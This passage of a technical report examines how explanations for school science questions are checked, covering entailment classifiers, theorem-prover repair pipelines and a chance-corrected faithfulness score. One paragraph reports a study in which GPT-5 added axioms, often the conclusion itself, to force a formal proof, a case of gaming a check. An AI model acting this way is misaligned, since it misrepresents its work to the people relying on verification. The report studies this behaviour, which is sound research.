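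The logical errors are more serious. In QASC, one explanation for the answer that chordates belong to the vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system. But two groups can share a trait without one belonging to the other. For example, cats and dogs both have fur, but cats are not a kind of dog.

### Ruling out the other options

A good argument for one option does not always rule out the others. Philosophers often hold that explanations are contrastive, meaning that they show why one thing is the case *rather than* another. For a multiple-choice question, a contrastive explanation gives a reason to prefer the correct answer to the other options.

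Valentino and colleagues counted the questions that had more than one plausible answer and an explanation that did not help distinguish between them. These made up 26.53% of the WorldTree sample and 49.02% of the QASC sample. One QASC question is about what plants require for reproduction. The answer is "animals", and the explanation is that plants need seed dispersal and animals probably disperse the seeds. This gives no reason to reject other options such as energy, nutrients and sunlight. The problem is partly due to the options, since a program chose many of QASC's wrong answers to be hard for language models and sometimes picked ones that are arguably right.

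Checking logical support also helps assess faithfulness, because an explanation that leaves two options equally open can't be the whole reason a system chose one of them.

### Classifiers that check one step at a time

Formalizing explanations by hand takes trained people and a lot of time. The simplest automatic substitute is an entailment classifier, a language model that takes premises and a conclusion in ordinary English and outputs whether the conclusion follows. It can check an entailment tree one step at a time. Its usual standard is what a reasonable person would infer, which is looser than strict logical validity.

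These classifiers can mistake a set of true statements for a good argument. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) collects 3,000 steps built from ARC and QASC material, some valid and some not. One invalid step infers "armor conducts electricity" from "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts heat". All three statements are true, but the first doesn't follow from the other two. GPT-4 rejected only 42.1% of invalid steps of this kind, compared with 90.0% of invalid steps that contained a false statement. It accepted 92.1% of valid steps made of true statements. GPT-4 is old now, but the bias is worth testing for in any checker, because explanations of correct answers in school science consist mostly of true statements.

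Checking support is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as support. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* gave annotators a list of more than 30 conditions and had them rate each argument's sufficiency from 1 to 5, with 4 or above counting as support. Annotators agreed on 79% of judgements, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier collections that had asked a yes-or-no question. By this standard, about three in four of the arguments written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT were insufficient.

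The same work scored classifiers with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, because one wrongly accepted step can ruin a whole tree. No classifier reached 70 out of 100 on arguments about ARC questions. The classifier from Entailer, a system built to answer from its explanations, scored 48, GPT-4 scored 59, and a much smaller model trained to imitate GPT-4's judgements scored 66. When GPT-4 accepted a step, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for the smaller model.

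Better checking can still help a solver. Using classifiers trained in this way in a tree-building system raised its accuracy on EntailmentBank questions from 72.8% to 79.2%. It also raised the average quality of the system's trees, each scored by its weakest step, from 71.6 to 75.2. GPT-4 both supplied the training judgements and scored the trees, so the improvement in tree quality, unlike the gain in accuracy, is partly circular.

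### Proving and repairing explanations

A theorem prover is a program that searches for formal proofs and checks every step mechanically, so it can't confuse true statements with a valid argument. But it only accepts formal logic, and someone has to do the translation. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, gave this job to a language model. Their pipeline, Explanation-Refiner, starts from a question, its correct answer and its gold explanation, and then works in rounds:

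1. The language model translates the facts into axioms, which the prover takes for granted, and the question and answer into a theorem to prove.
2. The prover, Isabelle, reports any syntax errors, and the model has up to three attempts to fix them.
3. The model sketches an argument in English, notes which facts it doesn't need, and turns the sketch into formal proof steps.
4. Isabelle checks the steps. If they all pass, the explanation counts as valid.
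5. If a step fails, the model sees which one and rewrites the explanation, often by adding a fact. The next round then begins, up to a maximum of ten.

A follow-up by Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, improved the translation and the feedback. The new pipeline, Faithful-Refiner, has the model work out each sentence's grammar before translating it, and check that words like "all" and "some" are correct in the real world. It also tests the axioms for contradictions, because any statement can be proved from contradictory axioms. It does this by giving the prover "False" as the theorem, which can be proved only if the axioms contradict each other.

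The table shows the share of explanations that passed before and after repair, out of 100 from each dataset.

| Pipeline and language model | QASC before | QASC after | WorldTree before | WorldTree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 (2024) | 12% | 55% | 2% | 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o (2025 rerun) | 4% | 26% | 2% | 13% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 (2025 rerun) | 4% | 38% | 3% | 31% |
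| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 10% | 79% | 9% | 56% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 90% | 7% | 73% |

The "before" figures are poor estimates of how many gold explanations are valid. Human annotators judged 39% of their WorldTree sample valid, while the pipelines started at 2% to 9%. Syntax errors often kept the prover from finding a proof, so a failure may reflect a faulty translation rather than an invalid explanation. The rates also depend a lot on the set-up. Explanation-Refiner repaired far fewer explanations when the 2025 study reran it on newer models than in 2024, so comparisons are safest within one study.

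The success rate also depends on how detailed the feedback is. In the 2025 study, the success rate with GPT-4o on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17% when the feedback showed only whether the proof had succeeded, and not which step had failed.

More recent tools check the reasoning a model writes before answering. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalizes each step as the model writes it and sends the model back if the step fails verification. On QASC, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's steps that failed fell from 45% to 16%. Gemini-2.5's accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 93% to 90%, even though more of the reasoning behind its correct answers passed verification. Qwen2.5-7B answered the QASC questions without writing any steps, so the system had no reasoning to check.

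### What the prover cannot see

A prover checks that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that either means the same as the original English. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from mathematics in which mistakenly reversing the order of two quantifiers turns the claim that a function has a highest point into the claim that for every point there is one at least as high. The prover accepts the second claim, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself.

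In the 2025 study by Quan and colleagues, removing the check on words like "all" and "some" increased errors of this kind in DeepSeek-V3's translations of science questions from QASC by 10 percentage points, to 35% of the sample inspected by hand. The share of explanations that the prover accepted still rose slightly, from 90% to 93%, so the success rate alone would have made the check look useless.

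Translation is especially risky when the original argument is wrong, because the translator may correct the mistake that the prover was supposed to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) reports this problem in a tool for checking students' mathematical proofs. Experts judged that the tool had misrepresented 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). A common cause was that the tool corrected a student's small error because it kept the formal version from compiling. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this problem by introducing errors into correct statements and checking whether the errors remain after translation.

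A model asked for a proof may also add the axioms it needs to complete one. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they had to finalise the translation before starting the proof, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of about 900 runs, mostly after failed attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, it had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Simply comparing the two stages reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start, which is much harder to detect.

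Researchers in this area call a translation "faithful" if it preserves the meaning of the English, regardless of how the system reached its answer. A paper whose title mentions faithful theorem proving is therefore not about faithful explanations.

### From valid to faithful

A valid explanation is not necessarily faithful. A proof that the facts entail the answer doesn't show that the system reasoned from those facts. Many valid arguments can support the same answer, and the system may have used a different one or none at all.

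Explanation-Refiner repairs explanations, starting with the correct answer and a human-written explanation, so the language model never has to choose an answer. In one example built from everyday sentences, the model has to show that there is a lady with a book, given that a woman is looking through a photo album. After the first two versions of the explanation fail, the model adds the premise that if a woman is perusing a photo album, then she is with a book, and the proof succeeds. This premise leads almost directly to the conclusion, so the proof no longer needs the fact that a photo album is a type of book.

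When people checked the explanations GPT-4 had repaired for QASC, they found false sentences in only 1.82% of them (one of 55). They cite the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are tetrapods without limbs. However, these explanations describe why the correct answer is right and were not used to choose it.

A prover's record of which facts it used doesn't help, because it lists the facts the *proof* needed. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) raises a similar problem in mathematics, where automated search looks for any proof that reaches the goal, and that proof may not follow the original argument.

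Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence against inferring faithfulness from validity. They gave GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two options, and had them write an explanation for both options. A program then tested whether each explanation entailed its option. The models produced valid explanations about equally often for right and wrong answers. Choosing the option with the valid explanation was correct only 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model can write a valid explanation for either option, a valid explanation for its answer is little evidence of why it chose that answer.

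However, the explanations for wrong answers needed about 6% more proof steps, introduced about 10% more new concepts, and contained more hedging words such as "might". Using these features together with validity identified the right option up to 77% of the time. The questions were not from science exams, and the models were weak by current standards, though stronger models are unlikely to be worse at producing arguments for a given answer.

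Faithful explanations can also fail the check, as the one for "erosion prevention" would. A repair loop would rewrite that explanation's two facts until a version passed, removing the evidence of the solver's mistake.

### Checking the answer without knowing the process

One reply is that a reader who only wants the right answer needn't care how the system found it. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author came up with it. Likewise, if an explanation's premises are true and the answer follows from them, the answer is true even if the system guessed. The annotations of ARC arguments described above are consistent with this, since no argument for a wrong answer got a passing score once annotators had checked the facts as well as the reasoning.

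*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a chain of thought into formal logic and uses a language model to supply any missing premises. It then lists every premise the reader must accept and whether each came from the source text or from common sense. Because a solver has checked the logic, the reader can concentrate on the premises.

A logic check depends on the reader being able to judge the explanation's premises. On puzzles that state all their rules, 94.1% of the reasoning chains that passed VeriCoT's check had correct answers, compared with 75.8% of all chains. On biomedical questions, only a quarter of chains passed, and 84.3% of those had correct answers, compared with 81.4% of all chains. A valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion, so unless the answer key was wrong, each wrong answer that passed must have involved a false premise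 or a mistranslation into logic, neither of which the solver could detect.

School science is easier to check, because most adults can tell whether people use wind to produce electricity. But checking one answer doesn't show whether the model will get the next one right. The language model that chose "electricity production" because "harnessed" tends to appear with energy can give a valid explanation for this question, but it will choose the wrong option when a question asks about harnessing a horse.

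## A faithfulness score for systems that choose facts and answer together

A single explanation can't show how a system reached its answer, but a pattern across many answers might. If a system bases its answers on the facts it selects, it should tend to be right when those facts are good and wrong when they aren't. In *Going Beyond Approximation*, Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2022) turned this idea into a score they called faithfulness, which Thayaparan and colleagues used again in their 2024 paper. Computing the score requires only the system's answers and selected facts, an answer key and a set of gold explanations.

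The score was designed to compare solvers that choose the facts and the answer in one calculation. We know exactly how these solvers choose, which makes it easier to see what the score does and doesn't measure.

### How integer programming picks the facts

The solvers described earlier find the heaviest permitted group of facts by integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices that obeys a set of rules. Every node and every link in the graph of hypothesis and facts has a variable y, which is 1 if the solver includes it and 0 if not. The solver then looks for the choices that maximise

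Σ W(j,k) × y(j,k), over all links between nodes j and k

where W(j,k) is the weight of the link. In the versions that Thayaparan and colleagues compared, these are the main rules:

- y(h) = 1. The hypothesis h is always included.
- y(j,k) ≤ y(j) and y(j,k) ≤ y(k). A link counts only if the solver includes the nodes at both ends.
- y(j,k) ≥ y(j) + y(k) − 1. If the solver includes both nodes, the link between them must count.
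- Σ y(f) ≤ 2, over all central facts f. The solver may include at most two central facts.

The third rule matters because links between two facts of the same kind have negative weights if the facts share words. Without the rule, the solver could include two overlapping facts without counting the penalty.

Suppose the hypothesis has links to three central facts, with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two facts overlap, so the link between them has a weight of −0.2. The first two give a total of 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, while the first and third give 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The solver includes the first and third, although the second is more relevant than the third.

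Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, described an early solver of this kind, later known as TableILP. Thayaparan and colleagues compared three successors, which share the rules above and differ mainly in how they learn the weights:

- *ExplanationLP* adjusts only about ten numbers, such as how much a shared word counts. It tries out different settings and keeps the one that gives the most correct answers. The language model that measures the similarity of sentences stays fixed.
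- *Diff-Explainer*, which Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues (2021), in *Diff-Explainer*, introduced, also trains the language model. This kind of training needs to know how a small change in the weights would alter the result, but yes-or-no choices usually don't respond to small changes. Diff-Explainer therefore lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, which makes its solutions approximate.
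- *Diff-Comb Explainer*, the system in the 2022 and 2024 papers, keeps the yes-or-no choices. During training, it solves the problem once, shifts the weights in a direction that should reduce the error, and solves it again. The difference between the two solutions guides the training.

These solvers are now of historical interest. On the Challenge part of ARC, TableILP answered 27% of questions correctly, ExplanationLP 40%, and the other two 43%. The 2022 paper already cites 81% for UnifiedQA, a language model trained on several question sets. The 2024 paper says its solver can't match large language models, but argues that small solvers trained on little data may still be useful in specialised fields. Researchers can also compute the score for any other system that gives an answer and shows some facts.

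### How the score works

The score sorts questions by whether the answer is correct and whether the system's explanation contains at least one gold fact.

| | At least one gold fact | No gold fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Counts as faithful | Counts as unfaithful |
| **Wrong answer** | Counts as unfaithful | Counts as faithful |

The overlap-based faithfulness score is the share of questions that count as faithful:

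F = (|C ∩ G| + |W ∩ N|) / |C ∪ W|

Here C is the set of questions the system answers correctly and W the set it gets wrong. G is the set of questions for which it shows at least one gold fact, and N the set for which it shows none. If a system answers 100 questions and gives 60 correct answers with a gold fact, 10 correct answers without one, 12 wrong answers with one and 18 wrong answers without one, its score is (60 + 18) / 100 = 0.78.

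The table gives the results on WorldTree, in percent.

| System | Faithfulness score | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with retrieved facts | 52.65 | 58.06 |
| BERT-large with retrieved facts | 51.23 | 59.32 |
| ExplanationLP | 71.11 | 62.57 |
| Diff-Explainer | 72.22 | 71.48 |
| Diff-Comb Explainer, trained on answers only | 73.37 | 72.04 |
| Diff-Comb Explainer, trained on answers and gold facts | 74.47 | 73.46 |

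BERT doesn't produce explanations, so Thayaparan and colleagues used the three facts that the search ranked highest, which BERT also received as input. They conclude that BERT's answers do not reflect its explanations, while the solvers' answers do, and that Diff-Comb Explainer is the most faithful of the solvers. (The same papers also score whether a system explains similar questions in similar ways.)

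One example question asks which type of precipitation consists of frozen raindrops, and the answer is sleet. Diff-Comb Explainer answers correctly and shows the facts that sleet is when raindrops freeze as they fall and that sleet is made of ice. At least one of these is a gold fact, so the question counts as faithful. Diff-Explainer also answers "sleet", but its facts are "snow falls" and "precipitation is when water falls from the sky". Neither is gold, so the question counts as unfaithful. This seems reasonable, since neither fact mentions sleet or freezing.

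The other example asks what most of the mass of an atom consists of, and the answer is protons and neutrons. Diff-Explainer and Diff-Comb Explainer both answer correctly and show the same two facts:

- The atomic mass is made of the number of protons and neutrons.
- Precipitation is when water falls from the sky.

Thayaparan and colleagues treat this as a correct answer with an incorrect explanation, because neither fact is gold. But the first fact contains the answer, shares several words with the hypothesis, and very probably helped that option win. The annotators didn't include it, and gold explanations leave out many relevant facts. The second fact has nothing to do with atoms. The system may have chosen it because it shares no words with the first and so carries no penalty, which lets even a slight similarity to the hypothesis increase the total weight.

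### What the score would be by chance

The meaning of a 74% score depends on what a system would score if its answers and facts were unrelated. Neither paper calculates this, so the derivation and proposed correction below are new to this report.

Let A be the system's accuracy and R the share of questions for which it shows at least one gold fact. If the two are statistically independent, then a fraction A × R of all questions have a correct answer and a gold fact, and a fraction (1 − A) × (1 − R) have a wrong answer and no gold fact. The expected score is the sum:

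E = AR + (1 − A)(1 − R)

For example, suppose a language model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a separate search program finds at least one gold fact for 90% of them. If the search succeeds equally often on the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong, the expected score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. This is as high as Diff-Comb Explainer's score, even though the facts have no connection with the answers.

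When R is 1, the expected score equals A. A strong black-box model paired with a good search program would therefore get a high faithfulness score simply because it answers well and the search works. At the other extreme, a system that answers every question wrong and never shows a gold fact gets a perfect score.

The actual score can differ from E only if answers and facts are associated. If the share of questions with both a correct answer and a gold fact is higher than AR by some amount d, the share with neither must also be higher by d, so

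F = E + 2d

The informative part of the score is therefore the gap between F and E, not F itself.

For any system that is right more than half the time, E is lowest when R = 0, where it equals 1 − A, and highest when R = 1, where it equals A. BERT-base has an accuracy of 58%, so under independence it could score anywhere from 42% to 58%. Its score of 53% is within this range, as is BERT-large's. ExplanationLP could score from 37% to 63% under independence, but it scores 71%, well above that range. These scores support the claim that ExplanationLP's right answers tend to go with gold facts, but they give no sign that BERT's do.

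These comparisons combine accuracies from WorldTree's test set with faithfulness scores from its development set, because the gold explanations for the test questions were not public. The papers also don't report R.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which measured the science teachers' agreement, can also correct this score for chance. Here, the two "annotators" are the answer key and the gold explanation. The first labels each question by whether the answer is right, and the second by whether the explanation contains a gold fact. Kappa is then

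κ = (F − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 0 if right answers and gold facts occur together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 if they always do. The language model and the separate search program described above would have a kappa of 0 instead of a score of 0.74.

Calculating kappa requires R, and the papers' precision figures set limits on it. R can't be lower than precision@1, because a question counts toward R if its top fact is gold. The upper limit comes from precision@2. ExplanationLP has a precision@2 of 40.41%, so its two facts include 0.81 gold facts per question on average, and at most 81% of questions can have one or more. BERT has three facts, so its upper limit also assumes that the third fact is gold no more often than the second.

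| System | Possible R | Expected score (E) | Actual score (F) | Possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with retrieved facts | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| BERT-large with retrieved facts | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.56 | 0.51 | −0.11 to 0.06 |
| ExplanationLP | 0.52 to 0.81 | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| Diff-Explainer | 0.57 to 0.84 | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
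| Diff-Comb Explainer | 0.63 to 0.95 | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.11 to 0.42 |

These ranges are rough because they combine test-set accuracy with development-set scores and assume that the precision figures describe the same facts as the faithfulness scores. But these approximations are unlikely to explain the gap between BERT and ExplanationLP. Even with R at its upper limit, ExplanationLP would need 84% accuracy on the development set to get its score by chance, and its accuracy on the test set is 63%.

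The ranking of the three solvers is much less certain. Their kappa ranges overlap almost completely, and ExplanationLP has the lowest faithfulness score but the highest minimum kappa. Diff-Explainer's accuracy is nine points higher than ExplanationLP's, but its faithfulness score is only one point higher. Because more accurate systems have higher expected scores, Diff-Explainer's answers may be less closely tied to gold facts than ExplanationLP's. Differences of one or two points could also be due to chance, since a score based on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points.

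A paper that gives all the counts makes these estimates unnecessary. *Case-Based Abductive Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes a solver that answers new questions partly by reusing facts from the explanations of similar questions. For each question, the version analysed selects one central fact, which was gold for 81.25% of the correct answers and 31.71% of the wrong ones. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but the percentages exactly fit a development set of 226, the size that Thayaparan and colleagues reported for WorldTree in 2020. The counts would then be:

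| | Gold central fact | No gold central fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 117 | 27 | 144 |
| **Wrong answer** | 26 | 56 | 82 |
| **Total** | 143 | 83 | 226 |

The faithfulness score is (117 + 56) / 226 = 0.77. With an accuracy of 0.64 and an R of 0.63, the expected score is 0.54, so kappa is 0.49.

One drawback of kappa is that it can reach 1 only if A and R are equal, because otherwise some right answers must lack a gold fact or some wrong answers must have one. With A at 0.80 and R at 0.90, the highest possible kappa is 0.62. Publishing all four counts would be best, because readers could then calculate any measure they prefer.

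### One gold fact is enough

The score also treats an explanation with one gold fact the same as a perfect one. Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2021), in *Explainable Inference Over Grounding-Abstract Chains for Science Questions*, give an example from ExplanationLP about a large piece of ice on the sidewalk on a warm day. The solver correctly answers that the ice will melt to form liquid water, and shows five facts:

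- A drop is a small amount of liquid.
- Forming something is a change.
- Ice wedging is mechanical weathering.
- Melting means changing from a solid into a liquid by adding heat energy.
- Weathering means breaking down surface materials into smaller pieces by weather.

Only the fact about melting explains the answer, since the two facts about weathering are about rocks. The question still counts as faithful because one gold fact is enough.

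The threshold makes a large difference. In the same paper, all of ExplanationLP's facts were gold for 33% of questions, at least one but not all for 58%, and none for 9%. R is therefore 0.91 if one gold fact is enough and 0.33 if every fact must be gold. With this version's accuracy of 61%, the score expected by chance is 0.59 under the first rule and 0.46 under the second.

The paper takes the 91% as evidence that the correct answers mostly come from plausible explanations. But if the figure covers all questions, as the wording suggests, many wrong answers must have had gold facts too, so finding a gold fact was evidently far from enough to find the answer. Only 61% of the answers were correct, so even if all of those came with a gold fact, another 30% of questions had a gold fact and a wrong answer. That would be about three-quarters of all the wrong answers, though the exact share is uncertain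 because the accuracy again comes from the test set.

The score probably also leaves out part of what decided the answer. The examples in these papers show only central facts, and the grounding facts come from a separate collection, so the score seems to depend on central facts alone. In the 2020 version of ExplanationLP, however, the weight on word overlap between the question and a fact was 0.98 for grounding facts and 0.10 for central facts. In the 2021 version, by contrast, removing the overlap between the hypothesis and central facts reduced accuracy from 61% to 39%, while removing the overlap with grounding facts reduced it only to 59%. A score that checks only whether a gold fact is present can't measure this difference in how much the central facts mattered.

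### Wrong answers that come from gold facts

The score assumes that a wrong answer with a gold fact is unfaithful. But a system can use a correct fact and still reach the wrong answer. One question asks why fanning a wood fire makes it burn hotter, and the answer is that fanning adds oxygen. ExplanationLP instead chose "increases the amount of wood there is to burn", based on two facts:

- More burning causes fire to be hotter.
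- Wood burns.

Thayaparan and colleagues say that the solver found at least one correct fact but drew the wrong inference, and they suspect that shared words misled it. If so, the facts are a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, even though the score counts the question as unfaithful. The facts contributed to the weight that led the solver to choose that option, and an engineer can use them to see what went wrong.

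In a similar example from the case-based solver, a girl finds a rock and wants to know which information would best help her identify it. The correct answer is the minerals it contains, but the solver chose the rock's size. Its explanation was that size is a property and that the properties of something can be used to identify it. The second fact is gold and supports the chosen answer, but it also supports the other options, since minerals and weight are properties too.

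The solver that chose "erosion prevention" in the wind example is a similar case. One of its two facts is gold, so the score would count its explanation as unfaithful even though it is faithful. If the solver used that fact but showed an irrelevant one in its place, the explanation would be less faithful, but the score would count the question as faithful.

The score can also be wrong when the answer is correct. The case-based solver correctly answered that a drought would affect farming more than boating, hiking or hunting. Its reasons were that a drought is an environmental change and that farming changes the environment. This is poor reasoning, because the question is about how the environment affects farming. But if this reasoning led the solver to its answer, the explanation is faithful, even though it counts as unfaithful because the central fact isn't a gold fact.

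These problems arise because gold explanations exist only for correct answers, so they can't show what a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would look like. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued in 2020 that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels, partly because researchers need to interpret wrong predictions as well as correct ones. The overlap-based score uses gold labels for both the answer and the facts.

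### Association without influence

Kappa removes the effect of chance, but right answers and gold facts can still occur together when the facts had no influence on the answer. Post-rationalization alone can produce this pattern, as when a program searches for facts using an answer that a language model has already chosen. The search usually finds gold facts if the answer is right, because the answer supplies the right search words, and is more likely to find other facts if the answer is wrong.

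Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the search finds a gold fact for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The faithfulness score is then 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. R is 0.78, the expected score is 0.67, and kappa is 0.58. That kappa is higher than the case-based solver's 0.49, even though none of the facts affected an answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme version of this problem, in which a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when the prediction is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights tend to accompany correct predictions, but the highlights don't show how the system made those predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that improved decisions show only a correlation between plausibility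 and the model's performance. The overlap-based score measures much the same correlation, using gold facts instead of human impressions.

The score can also miss a real influence. In the WorldTree experiments, adding retrieved facts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 45% to 58% and BERT-large's from 50% to 59%. The facts evidently affected many answers, but both models' faithfulness scores are consistent with chance. This may be because BERT also benefited from useful facts that weren't in the gold explanations, or because the score checks whether a gold fact is present, not how BERT used it. BERT's low score is therefore weak evidence that the facts didn't affect its answers.

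The design of integer-programming solvers is better evidence of their faithfulness than this score is, because the facts in the winning group contribute to its weight by definition. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers should test such claims rather than trust them. In Diff-Explainer, for example, variables can take values between 0 and 1, so many facts can each contribute a little to the result, but the evaluation considers only the top two. To test whether those two determined the answer, researchers would have to remove or change them and see whether the answer changed.

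### When the score is useful

The score's main advantage is that anyone with a system's output and a set of gold explanations can compute it in seconds, without human judges, extra runs or access to the model.

With the correction for chance, the score measures whether the answer and the explanation tend to be good or bad together. They clearly do for the case-based solver, whose answer was right 82% of the time (117 of 143) when its central fact was gold, but only 33% of the time (27 of 83) when it wasn't. Users don't have the gold explanation, but those who can recognise a good fact would have a useful sign of when to trust the answer. Given these figures, developers may also get better answers by helping the solver find better facts.

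A low kappa also gives developers good reason to investigate how a system uses its facts. In one of the examples for Diff-Explainer, a question asks which graph would best show changes in temperature over 24 hours. PathNet, a neural system that links facts through shared terms, answered "circle graph", but the fact it showed, that a line graph is used for showing change over time, supports a different option. If this happened often, the right facts would appear with wrong answers nearly as often as with right ones, and kappa would be close to 0.

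The score is least informative for the models that now answer almost every school science question correctly. If a model makes no mistakes, F equals R, the share of questions with a gold fact, and there are no wrong answers to compare with. A model with 98% accuracy gets only ten of 500 questions wrong, so a few of those can change kappa considerably. Researchers could use harder questions, but few of those have gold explanations.

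## Explanatory consistency across similar questions

The overlap-based faithfulness score needs wrong answers, so it doesn't work for a model that answers every question correctly. Researchers can still compare the model's explanations with one another, since questions that test the same science should get the same central facts. A solver that explains one question about boiling with a fact about heat energy, and another with a fact about kitchens, is probably matching words instead of applying a principle. Thayaparan and colleagues score this consistency with explanatory consistency@K, which they published alongside their faithfulness score.

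### Why similar questions should share facts

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. On the "unificationist" account of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, a good explanation shows that seemingly unrelated events follow the same rule. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers both the orbits of planets and the fall of objects on Earth. *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions* (Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas, 2020) tested whether unification helps to find the facts that explain a school science question.

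Their method gives each fact two scores and adds them with different weights. The first measures the words that the fact shares with the question and its answer. The second, the unification score, uses the 100 most similar questions that already have gold explanations:

U(f) = Σ sim(q, q′), over the similar questions q′ whose gold explanation contains fact f

Here sim(q, q′) is the similarity between the new question q and the older question q′. One question asks for an example of a force producing heat, and the answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The gold explanation includes the fact that friction causes the temperature of an object to increase. Word matching alone ranked this fact 1,472nd. With the unification score it ranked 21st, helped by similar questions such as one about rubbing sandpaper on wood.

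Adding the unification score raised mean average precision on the development questions from 46.1 to 54.5. The gain was largest for facts about causes, processes and conditions (24.8 to 36.8). Alone, the unification score reached only 21.9. Similar questions share some facts, but each also needs facts of its own.

Counts of fact reuse in WorldTree agree with this. In the original 1,680 questions, Jansen and colleagues found that an average question shares at least one gold fact with 17 others, at least two with 9, and at least three with 5. In the larger second version, Valentino and Freitas found that a few central facts appear very often. The most common, that boiling or evaporation changes a liquid into a gas by increasing heat energy, helps explain 33 questions. The most reused facts also tend to explain questions that share less wording with them, as expected of general principles.

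Some of this reuse comes from how the annotators worked. Their software showed them earlier explanations with similar content, and a second annotator checked each new explanation for consistency with the existing ones. Annotators working separately would probably have chosen the same facts less often.

### How the score works

To score a system on one question, a program first finds the question's neighbours, which are the questions whose gold explanations share at least K facts with its own. It then compares the system's explanations for them:

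Consistency@K = Σ |Eᵢ ∩ E| / Σ |Eᵢ|, over all neighbours i

E is the set of facts the system shows for the question, and Eᵢ is the set it shows for neighbour i. The gold explanations determine only which questions count as neighbours.

Suppose a system explains a question with the facts {a, b} and explains its three neighbours with {a, c}, {b, d} and {e, f}. The first two neighbours' explanations each share one fact with {a, b}, and the third shares none. The neighbours' explanations contain six facts in total, so the score is 2/6, or 33%.

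The 2022 paper's wording suggests a different calculation, the share of neighbours that have at least one fact in common with the question, which would give 2/3, or 67%, in this example. The 2024 paper's description matches the formula.

A perfect system would not score 100%. If a system showed the full gold explanation for every question, two six-fact explanations with exactly K facts in common would overlap by K/6, which is 17% at K = 1 and 50% at K = 3. These percentages are not ceilings for the solvers, which show at most two central facts, but a perfect solver would also score below 100%. At K = 1, two questions can be neighbours because both gold explanations contain "an animal is a kind of organism", a fact that appears in 89 explanations. Such questions may test different science and should then get different central facts. Thayaparan and colleagues don't report what the gold explanations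 would score, so it is hard to know whether 40% is too low or too high.

### The published results

The table shows the results for WorldTree's development questions, in percent, with precision@2 for comparison.

| System | Consistency@3 | Consistency@2 | Consistency@1 | Precision@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 21.42 | 15.69 | 11.64 | 30.19 |
| ExplanationLP | 29.04 | 14.14 | 11.79 | 40.41 |
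| Diff-Explainer | 39.04 | 20.64 | 17.01 | 41.91 |
| Diff-Comb Explainer, trained on answers only | 49.04 | 29.99 | 18.88 | 45.75 |
| Diff-Comb Explainer, trained on answers and gold facts | 43.33 | 33.36 | 20.71 | 47.57 |

Every system scores higher as K rises, because the neighbours become more alike. For a solver that shows two facts per question, a score of 43% means that a question and its neighbour share slightly less than one fact on average.

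Thayaparan and colleagues conclude that Diff-Comb Explainer learns to apply consistent inference to similar questions, and its lead over the other systems at every K supports this. The evidence for solvers in general is weaker, because ExplanationLP is level with plain retrieval at K = 1 and slightly behind at K = 2, though it leads by almost eight points at K = 3.

Oddly, training on answers alone gave a higher score at K = 3 than training on both answers and gold facts (49.04 against 43.33). The papers don't explain this. Perhaps training on answers rewards any fact that helps pick the right option, so the solver can reuse one general fact across similar questions. Training on gold facts pushes it towards the facts that annotators chose for each question, which should raise precision and may reduce repetition. Precision did rise, but so did consistency at K = 2 and K = 1. Questions that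 share three facts also share two, so the improvement at K = 2 must come from pairs with exactly two facts in common. It isn't obvious why joint training would help those pairs and harm pairs with more in common.

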